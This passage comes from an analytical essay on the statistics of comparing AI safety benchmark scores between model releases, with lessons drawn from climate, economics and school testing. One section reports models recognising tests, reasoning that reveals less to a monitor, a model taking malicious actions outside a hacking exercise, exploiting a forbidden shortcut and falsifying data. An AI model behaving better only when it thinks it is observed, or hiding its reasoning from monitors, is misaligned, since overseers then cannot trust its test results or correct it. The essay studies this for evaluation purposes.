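If there is no real difference, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. An exact calculation with 62 coin tosses gives about 0.03. Comparing 8.0% with 9.8% as if they came from separate sets of prompts gives 0.16 (own calculation).

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, because they want to know only whether a model became worse. This halves the p-value when the score has fallen. A tester has to choose the direction in advance, since choosing it after seeing the scores doubles the rate of false detections.

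The paired p-value covers only the noise from prompts and answers. That noise gives the difference a standard error of 0.79 points. If each release also has an independent session error of one point, the total standard error is 1.62 points, and the 1.8-point rise is only 1.1 standard errors. Even a session error of 0.33 points would raise the p-value above 0.05 (own calculation).

Running each release in ten sessions would bring the 1.8-point rise back to about two standard errors (own calculation). Running the old and new releases side by side, with the same grader and at the same hours, would take fewer sessions, because much of the session error would affect both scores and cancel in the difference.

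The size of session errors depends on the setup. Kübler and colleagues ran one small Llama model on about 25,000 capability questions, then repeated the test once unchanged and three times with different software, hardware or numbers of processors. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of verdicts changed, but the overall score moved by at most 0.15 points, no more than the changed verdicts would produce by chance. Assuming a session error of one point is therefore too pessimistic for a model that runs on the tester's own machines and is scored by fixed rules. The experiment does not cover hosted services or language-model graders, and replacing a grader can move a score by several points.

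A developer with 16 policy areas also has to combine 16 comparisons. Pooling all the changed answers works best if safety declined a little everywhere. To catch a decline in one area, Kübler and colleagues take the area with the most significant fall and simulate how large that fall would be if each changed answer were equally likely to be better or worse. With 16 areas of similar size, the fall must be about 2.7 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.6 for a single area chosen in advance (own calculation).

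They also suggest saving money by removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved one large benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The method is riskier for safety tests of new releases. It would drop a request that the old model always refused, but if the new model helps with that request, that is the kind of fault the tester is looking for.

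### Small averages and large changes underneath

Two releases can have nearly the same average and still differ on many questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for such differences with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of that change, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. Cacioli applied it to individual questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Four small models each answered 2,000 questions ten times.

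From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by only 2.8 points, although the index counted 306 questions as improved and 254 as worse. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, but each improved in the other subjects tested.

The index overstates the number of real changes. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, and it is small because a model answers many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time. A change of two correct answers out of ten therefore counts as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least two correct answers half the time (own calculation).

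Cacioli used a permutation test to guard against this. Its published limits, 229 changes in either direction for Llama and 299 for Qwen, match those expected if a coin toss decided the direction of each change, given totals of 426 and 560 changes (own calculation). The test therefore seems to check whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, not whether there are more changes than noise would produce. Cacioli also gives conflicting totals of changed questions for Llama, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

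The main finding for Qwen still holds. At least half of its 560 changed questions shifted by nine or ten answers out of ten, which random answers would almost never produce. That is at least 280 questions, or 14% of the test (own calculation).

Cacioli also compared the index with single answers at temperature zero for the Llama pair. The single answers missed 42% of the changes that the index counted as reliable, and 25% of the changes they did show were not reliable by the index. Both figures are rough because the index itself produces false detections.

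A safety audit should not let prompts that became safe offset prompts that became unsafe. If 40 prompts change in each direction, McNemar's test will show no net change, but the 40 new failures may all concern the same drug or weapon. Cacioli recommends publishing the share of changed questions alongside the average. A safety tester could also rerun the newly unsafe prompts, remove those that changed by chance, and list the rest by topic.

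*HelpBench* is closer to safety, though it measures the quality of advice rather than harmful behaviour. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) used it to ask 18 models 450 questions about scams, hacked accounts, stalking and similar problems, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against experts' checklists. Between versions of the same family and size, most scores changed by −3 to +2 points. Every difference was significant at p < 0.001 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the rises with the falls.

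These p-values do not account for errors shared by all the answers from one model. If those errors were independent between models and had a standard deviation of one point, a two-point change would be at most 1.4 standard errors and a three-point change at most 2.1 (own calculation). The results are good evidence that the grader scored the two sets of answers differently, but weaker evidence that the advice changed.

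The only large change was a 16-point rise from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.6 Plus, much of it in delivery. The older model incurred 86% of the possible penalties for poor delivery, such as unclear or overwhelming answers, and the newer one incurred 34%. Gains on factual points were about five percentage points. The grader's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on facts but only 0.78 on delivery, so the biggest improvement was where the grader was least reliable.

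### Breaks in a trend

With more releases, analysts can look for a break in a trend. The best-known example is the 50% time horizon, a capability measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

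Many people think progress on this measure sped up in 2024. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a LessWrong post, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon and estimated the date where they met. That date was March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. Another analyst repeatedly removed a fifth of the models at random and refitted the lines. Half of the estimated breaks fell between about February and May 2024, but one in 20 fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

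Removing points at random shows whether the break depends on a few models, but it does not test whether the errors are independent. There are two reasons to think they are not.

One is the choice of models, since both analysts kept only those that set a new record. Among ten equally capable models, chance alone would produce about three records, each higher than the last (own calculation). A lucky score also raises the record that later models must beat, so whether a later model is included depends on the errors of earlier ones. Published safety scores would have a similar problem if developers withheld releases that scored badly.

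The other reason is that all models attempt the same tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the researcher is least certain about the noise in the estimated task lengths. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the horizons of all recent models will also be too high. Older models fail those tasks anyway, so their horizons will hardly change, and progress will look faster than it is. Other reasonable modelling choices mostly lower recent models' 50% horizons and often raise their 80% horizons, but these changes generally fall within the wide intervals.

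METR has also changed its tasks. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the first hint of faster progress in 2024 rested on six models. An update then added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and produced a faster trend. The horizon now grows tenfold a year, according to the title, so it doubles about every 3.6 months (own calculation) instead of every seven. The update strengthens the case for a speed-up but does not independently confirm it, because many of the models and tasks are the same. An analyst trying to date a break in safety scores would likewise have to retest the old models after every change to the benchmark.

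### How developers describe small differences

Large developers seldom report formal tests of small safety differences in their system cards. In its July 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" in tests covering the company's usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, including deceiving users and cooperating with misuse, as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8".

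OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that combine text and images, and that its regression on hateful content "is not statistically significant".

A non-significant difference may still be real if the test was too small to detect it. To justify calling two releases "comparable", a developer has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Suppose two equally safe releases disagree on 6.2% of prompts, as in the McNemar example, and the developer chooses a limit of one percentage point. The developer would then need about 5,300 prompts for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, even if there were no session errors (own calculation).

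OpenAI usefully publishes scores for older models next to those of the new one, and warns readers not to compare them with scores from other system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. But the older models' scores may come from later versions than those first released. If so, the comparison shows how the new model differs from the current version of the old one, not how the product changed between launches.

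Scores can also depend on the reasoning setting used in a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs safety tests such as disallowed content at the lowest reasoning setting and capability tests at the highest. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports several alignment results at maximum reasoning effort. A reader who puts results from two cards on one graph could mistake a difference in effort for a difference between models. Setup mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and, 19 days later, corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because of a misconfiguration.

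With some hosted models, even which model answered is uncertain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Of two testing companies, Artificial Analysis included those answers in a blended score, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In a test of long tasks, the switch could happen partway through a task and appear only in a separate log entry. A change in how often the service switches models would move a blended score even if both models stayed the same.

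One comparison in the Astra card is large enough for a useful calculation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each continue every task from the same point. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. McNemar's statistic is smallest if no task was flagged for both models, and even then it is 14.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002 (own calculation). Random variation in the models' answers is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

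A more serious concern is that the monitor judges misalignment from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there, so some of the reduction in flags could come from reasoning that reveals less. To check, people could judge a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

### When models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in use. If each release recognises more tests than the last, safety scores will improve even if behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not. If it recognises 20% of the test prompts, it answers 8.4% of them unsafely. If the next release recognises 60%, that figure falls to 5.2% (own calculation).

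No method described so far would catch this. The measured score really did change, so the improvement would appear again in repeated runs, be significant in a paired comparison, and remain after a correction for autocorrelation. Unlike a session error, the bias can also grow in one direction from release to release.

There is clear evidence that recent models voice such suspicions more often. In OpenAI's simulation with Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the next version of Astra showed still more signs of awareness but "performed similarly" to its predecessor on most alignment tests. In thezvi's view, similar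 scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that safety is getting worse. That follows only if awareness improves behaviour in those tests, which the scores alone cannot establish.

OpenAI checked this directly in the Codex simulation by leaving out every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still might. A model that writes less revealing reasoning would also be harder to catch.

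Some results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But in a simulated hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban on internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. Such awareness could make a model look less safe if it attacks only targets it believes are fake.

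The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's tests while pretending to be aligned. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in the shortcut test does not show how Astra would behave elsewhere. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. In one of its scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Noise could not plausibly explain that gap, but it is uncertain whether users of the two models would see a similar difference.

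## Other fields: how benchmark noise differs

Climatologists, economists and school testers dealt with persistent errors and changing instruments long before anyone benchmarked language models. The noise in their data differs from benchmark noise in several ways, so only some of their remedies work for benchmarks.

### Central England since 1659

The Central England temperature series, perhaps the longest thermometer record in the world, averages readings from stations between Lancashire, London and Bristol into one value per year. *Changepoint Detection* (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2022) fitted six models to the 362 values from 1659 to 2020. It compared them with the Schwarz criterion and converted the results into a probability for each model, assuming that all six were equally plausible beforehand.

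| Mean temperature | Noise | Changes found | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trend line in each period | Independent | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 64% |
| Separate trend line in each period | AR(1) | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 11% |
| Trend lines that must join | Independent | 1973 | 12% |
| One slope throughout, with steps | AR(1) | 1988 | 5% |
| No changes | Correlation that fades very slowly | None | 5% |
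| No changes | Slowly fading correlation plus AR(1) | None | 3% |

Ordinary AR(1) persistence makes no difference to the dates. When the model allows the trend to change, the estimated ρ is 0.06, which gives an inflation factor of about 1.1 (own calculation). Correlation that fades very slowly makes a large difference, because it can explain the whole record without any change in the trend. The models with changes fit the record better, but the two models without changes still have a combined probability of 8%.

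The changes detected also depend on the assumed shape of the mean. When Shi and colleagues modelled it as flat stretches with no trend, they found seven changes. Two of these, in 1740 and 1741, only mark off one very cold year, and the last few are steps that follow the gradual warming. This model scored slightly better on the Schwarz criterion than the one with trend lines, but the criterion is unreliable for choosing between them. In 500 artificial series with a long-term trend, it selected the right kind of model only 18% of the time.

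The staircase problem may explain why methods disagree about whether there was a change in 1892. Cho and Fryzlewicz analysed the yearly averages from 1878 to 2019. WCM.gSa and DeCAFS both found changes in 1892 and 1988, and DepSMUCE did too at a false-detection rate of 20%. None of these methods fits a steady trend. The model of Shi and colleagues, which fits trend lines, has no change between 1739 and 1988. If a developer's models became slightly safer with every release, a test that looks only for steps could likewise attribute the improvement to just one or two releases.

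The changes in 1700 and 1739 probably come from the instruments. Before 1722 the available thermometer records did not overlap, so the series' compilers bridged the gaps with weather diaries and measurements from Utrecht. Until 1760, observers generally kept thermometers in unheated rooms instead of outdoors.

### Has global warming sped up?

Global temperature has more memory than the yearly Central England averages, partly because the oceans respond slowly to random changes in the atmosphere. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues searched four global records up to 2023 for changes in the warming rate. As in the earlier temperature example, the result depended on how they treated autocorrelation. With AR(1) noise, they found a change in the 1960s or early 1970s in every record and none afterwards. When they assumed independent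 errors, they also found spurious changes in 2000 and 2012 in HadCRUT, a British record.

The test had little power to detect a recent change. In HadCRUT, warming was 53% faster after 2012 than from 1970 to 2012, but it would have had to be more than 100% faster to be statistically significant. For a speed-up that began in 2010, the smallest detectable increase is 84% with data up to 2024, 58% up to 2030 and 39% up to 2040. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the rate of increase of global warming*, the climate scientist Richard Allan pointed out that satellite and ocean measurements already show Earth heating at an increasing rate. Those measurements fluctuate less from year to year than surface temperature does.

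Instead of waiting for more data, Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), removed some of the noise. They modelled monthly temperature as

temperature = smooth trend + a × volcanic dust + b × El Niño index + c × sunspot number + noise

where El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. Each influence acts after a delay, which they estimated along with a, b and c. They then subtracted the three influences and tested what remained, allowing for autocorrelation.

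The speed-up did not reach 95% confidence without this adjustment. After the adjustment, a test for a curved trend gave more than 98% confidence in all five records, and a search for a change in slope gave more than 99%, with the change in 2013 or 2014. The result depends partly on the two very hot years at the end, 2023 and 2024. When they were excluded, only two of the five records reached 95% in the search for a change in slope.

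Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the adjustment as exact, even though nobody knows precisely how much of a hot year is due to El Niño. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, repeated the search for acceleration with data up to 2025. The p-value was 0.06 for the average of six unadjusted records, and below 0.001 when the same model included both the trend and the three natural influences. This partly answers Lenssen's objection, because the test then accounts for uncertainty in the size of each influence, but it still cannot show whether the El Niño index captures all of El Niño's effects.

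Hausfather was mainly criticising another 2026 paper, by Jin and Pu, who tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and kept the one with the greatest contrast. As far as Hausfather could tell, they did not correct for the search. They also fitted a separate line to the years since 2011, which is steeper because it starts 0.11°C below the end of the earlier line. This procedure produced a false speed-up in 22% to 34% of 5,000 artificial records with constant warming and realistic persistence. An analyst who picks the most striking break in a safety series makes the same mistake, even if every later calculation is correct.

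Safety testers can also measure a source of noise separately and subtract it. For example, they can estimate how lenient a grader is in a given week from its marks on stored answers. If such influences account for half the variance of the noise, removing them lets the same test detect a change about 30% smaller (own calculation). Lenssen's objection also applies here, because the estimated leniency is uncertain.

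### When the weather station moves

A weather station that moves to a cooler site records a drop in temperature even if the climate has not changed. According to *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem*, an American station moves or changes instruments about six times a century. The paper examines monthly temperatures in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, from 1901 to 2000. The station's history lists moves in 1921, 1939, 1956 and 1987, the last two with new instruments.

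A search of the Tuscaloosa record alone found changes in April 1939 and July 1957, close to two of the documented moves, but missed the other two. The fitted model combines a drop of 2.3°C across the two changes with an upward trend of 3.1°C over the century (own calculation from the monthly trend). The size of that trend is doubtful because the model leaves out two moves, but the fit shows how instrument changes and a real trend can hide each other.

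The researchers then subtracted the average of three neighbouring stations, which share Tuscaloosa's weather but not its moves. They found changes in 1909, 1919, 1933 and 1990. They count the last three as matches for the moves of 1921, 1939 and 1987, although the dates are off by two to almost six years. They did not detect the 1956 move, and the 1909 change may come from the neighbours, since one changed its observation time in 1906 and another moved in 1915.

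A safety tester can use an unchanged snapshot as the neighbouring station and run it in the same sessions as the new release. By the earlier formula for the difference between two scores, subtracting the snapshot's score reduces noise only if the correlation between their errors is above one half. Suppose both models have an unsafe share of 8%, session errors are typically one point and affect both models equally, and item noise is independent between them. With 1,000 items, subtracting the snapshot's score lowers the typical error only from 1.3 to 1.2 points, because it also adds the snapshot's item noise. With 10,000 items, the error falls from 1.0 to 0.4 points (own calculation).

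A hosted reference model can change without notice, much as a neighbouring station can move. An open model run on the tester's own machines is safer in this respect, but it will not share errors that come from the provider's servers. Using several references makes it easier to tell which one has changed.

### Laws that never existed

Economists often study a law by comparing how wages changed in states that passed it with how they changed in states that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested this method on made-up laws. They took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 of the 50 states at random, and pretended that a law had taken effect there in a random year between 1985 and 1995.

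Since the laws were imaginary, a 5% test should have reported an effect about 5% of the time. With individual wages and no correction, it reported one 67.5% of the time, partly because women in the same state and year share economic conditions, much as items in one run share a session error. Averaging the wages within each state and year reduced the rate only to 44%, because conditions also persist from one year to the next.

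Bertrand and colleagues drew whole states at random from the data and repeated the exercise with fewer years to see how the length of the series matters.

| Years of data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False effects | 5.5% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 15% | 20% | 49% |

With only two or three years of data, the false detection rate is about right, just as autocorrelation does not raise false detections when there is only one benchmark score on each side of a release. The problem grows with the length of the series, so it matters more for services scored weekly than for product lines with a few releases. Of the 65 published economics studies that Bertrand and colleagues considered vulnerable, only five had attempted a correction.

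The usual correction, estimating ρ and adjusting for AR(1) noise, only lowered the rate from 49% to 24%. One reason is that short series make ρ look too small. Another is that wages do not follow an AR(1) pattern. Their correlations one, two and three years apart were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.33, while AR(1) noise that starts at 0.51 would fall to 0.26 and 0.13 (own calculation). Very persistent noise plus a fresh error each year describes wages better. The fresh error arises because each state's average comes from a limited sample of women.

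Safety scores probably have a similar structure, since a persistent error from the grader or server combines with fresh noise from items and answers. Suppose a company draws 1,000 new requests every week, the unsafe share is 8%, and the grader adds an error of typically half a point with a weekly ρ of 0.9. The correlation between neighbouring scores is then 0.23, so an AR(1) correction would use an inflation factor of 1.6, when the true factor is 5.6. In a long series where the date of the possible change is known, a nominal 5% test has a false-detection rate of 41% without the correction and 29% with it (own calculation). A low correlation between neighbouring scores therefore does not show that persistence is harmless.

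When Bertrand and colleagues made their imaginary laws apply in ten randomly chosen years, instead of permanently from one date, the rate of false effects fell to 5%. Legislators can't switch a law on and off like that, but a model provider can randomly assign requests or days to the old and new releases for a few weeks. Errors that change slowly then affect both releases about equally.

The other successful method averages each state's results before and after the law, then compares the states. With an adjustment for small samples, it worked even with ten states. A product line is only one "state", but unchanged snapshots can serve as the others. If a tester scores 19 snapshots before and after the release date, and the new release differs from the old one by more than any of the snapshots changed, the p-value is 1 in 20 (own calculation). This test needs no estimate of ρ, but it assumes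 that the setup affects the changing product no more than the snapshots. That assumption may fail if a new grader scores the new model's answers incorrectly because of their style.

### School tests and the 1986 reading scores

PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The OECD set each subject's scale when that subject was first the test's main focus, with the average across OECD countries at 500 points and the standard deviation at 100.

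Later tests contain some questions from earlier ones, so the OECD can place new results on the old scale. But the repeated questions don't all become harder or easier by the same amount, and a different selection would have placed the new results slightly higher or lower. The uncertainty this adds is the link error. As Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, explain, the uncertainty of a trend combines it with the sampling error of both tests:

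standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

In an invented example, a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each test, the link error is 3 points, and the average falls by 8 points. The fall is 2.3 standard errors if the link error is ignored, which would count as significant, but 1.7 if it is included. Using more repeated questions would reduce the link error, but testing more pupils would not, just as adding items does not reduce a session error.

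Link error does not cover every change in a test. The OECD notes that when the framework that defines a test's content changes, score comparisons may also reflect a shift in what the test emphasizes. For mathematics, this affects comparisons between 2022 and earlier years.

Changing the conditions of a test can change scores even when the questions stay the same. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme, reported a fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds that was too steep to be believable after two years. The testers had rearranged the booklets since 1984, so pupils answered the reading questions in a different order, alongside other subjects and with different timing. In 1988 they gave the old and new versions to comparable random groups of pupils and found that the changed conditions accounted for much of the apparent fall.

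AI testers can run this experiment more simply than schools, which need two groups because pupils who have taken one version of the test remember it. Testers can run both versions on the same model snapshot, and the first run won't affect the second as long as the service keeps no record between conversations. The difference in scores then shows the effect of the new conditions on that snapshot.

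Replacing a benchmark's items may affect some models' scores more than others, so benchmarks have a link error too. Suppose a developer replaces the items and five old snapshots score on average 0.8 points more unsafe on the new set, and this shift has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across snapshots. Subtracting 0.8 points from a new release's score makes it comparable with old scores on average, but adds an error of about 0.66 points to that score (own calculation). System cards that compare scores from different benchmark versions should include this error in their margins of error.

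### Where the memory lies

The table compares the three fields with safety scores taken once per release.

| | Climate | State wages | PISA | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of persistent error | Oceans and atmosphere | The economy | The test and its link to earlier ones | Grader, items, software and servers |
| Series | 100 to 362 years, evenly spaced | 21 years in each of 50 states | A handful of tests, years apart | Three to ten releases, unevenly spaced |
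| Date of a possible change | Often unknown | Known from the law | Test dates known, causes harder to date | Release known, instrument changes often not |
| Limits of the scale | None that matter | None that matter | No fixed ends | 0% and 100% |
| Can the subject react to the test? | No | Hardly | Yes, through effort | Yes, if it recognises the test |
| Can testers measure the past again? | No | No | No | Yes, while the model is available |

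In climate and wage data, most of the autocorrelation comes from the quantity being measured. An El Niño lasts just as long however accurately temperature is recorded, so researchers have to model the persistence or collect more years of data. The autocorrelation in safety scores comes mostly from the testing setup around the model, which testers can keep fixed, duplicate or vary on purpose. They should usually improve the measurement design before trying a more complex statistical correction. Faults that a new release inherits from the previous one are an exception, because they belong to the models and a better grader won't remove them.

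The short series of releases are also unevenly spaced, while most corrections assume equal intervals, so no single ρ describes the correlation between successive releases in a product line. If a grader's error has a correlation of 0.8 from one month to the next, the correlation is 0.64 for releases two months apart but only 0.13 for releases nine months apart (own calculation).

A public release date is less helpful than it seems, because developers often revise their prompts and graders at about the time they test a new model. By contrast, there is no reason for a weather station to be moved in the year the climate changes. A log of every change to the test would help, as station histories do even though they are often incomplete.

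Unlike temperatures, benchmark scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and their sampling noise shrinks near those limits. On 1,000 items, the standard error from item sampling is 0.54 points at an unsafe share of 3% but only 0.22 points at 0.5%, so a test that assumes constant noise will be wrong after a large improvement. If none of the 1,000 answers is unsafe, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.3% (own calculation). Analysts can use exact methods for counts, or work with log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

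Grader mistakes also matter more near the limit. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe and catches every unsafe one, a model with a true unsafe share of 0.5% will score 1.5%, and two-thirds of its recorded failures will be grading mistakes (own calculation). A slight change in the grader could then affect the score more than any plausible change in the model. Converting scores to log-odds does not remove this error, so people have to check the recorded failures.

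Pupils, unlike the weather, can respond to being measured, and they may try less hard on a test that has no consequences for them. The OECD therefore considers signs of engagement when it compares results from 2018 and 2022. These checks resemble attempts to measure whether a model recognises a test, except that a model that recognises one may behave better than usual, while an unmotivated pupil does worse.

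### Measuring old models again

A tester who has an old model's weights can run it again with today's items, grader and software, whereas no one can remeasure the weather of 1900 with a modern thermometer. Ten models released over three years can then be measured in the same week, so the time between their releases no longer affects instrument error. If the tester also runs the models in random order over several sessions, slow drift in the grader or server affects them all about equally.

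Re-measuring an old model does not fully recreate the old product. The tester may lack the product's original system prompt and filters, and current software may round numbers differently. Newer models also have an unfair advantage if developers trained them on published test items that did not exist when the old model was made. Using new, unpublished items avoids this advantage.

Outsiders can rerun a closed model only until the provider withdraws it. After that, its old scores are for them like temperature readings from 1900, which cannot be taken again. The provider may still have the weights, so it could rerun the model internally or give an independent tester access.

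A tester who kept every answer from the retired model can re-mark them with today's grader, so that old and new scores use the same grading standard. The stored answers cannot show how the model would have handled new items, a new system prompt or different test software. If the tester kept only the total score, they cannot correct for a new grader either.

Testers can prepare by running both releases side by side for several weeks while both are still available. This gives the kind of overlap that the Central England record lacks before 1722. If each release overlaps only with the next, a tester can still compare distant releases by adding up the differences, but the errors accumulate. With an independent error of half a point in each comparison, the difference between the first and fifth releases has an error of one point (own calculation). Including the same open model in every comparison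 prevents this accumulation for errors that affect the open model and the releases equally.

### Remedies that need longer series

Several of the climate methods need more data than a series of model releases provides. Shi and colleagues could compare slowly fading noise with real changes as explanations because they had 362 values, and they note that shorter records don't allow this. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted their three natural influences to 900 monthly values covering 75 years. A team with ten releases cannot estimate the influence of its graders, servers and prompts in the same way.

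Benchmark testers can often make up for a short record of scores by running an experiment. Climatologists have to wait for another El Niño to learn more about its effect, but a tester can mark the same 1,000 answers with the old and new versions of a grader and measure the difference directly.

A service with hundreds of scores can use more of the statistical methods, including corrections based on the long-run variance and searches for a change whose date is unknown. The wage data suggest that it still shouldn't rely on an AR(1) correction alone. To estimate how often its test gives false positives, the monitoring team can copy Bertrand and colleagues and assign imaginary release dates to the scores of an unchanged snapshot. A year of weekly scores gives only a rough estimate, because imaginary dates a few weeks apart share most of their data. Running many unchanged snapshots adds information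 faster than extending one series, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.
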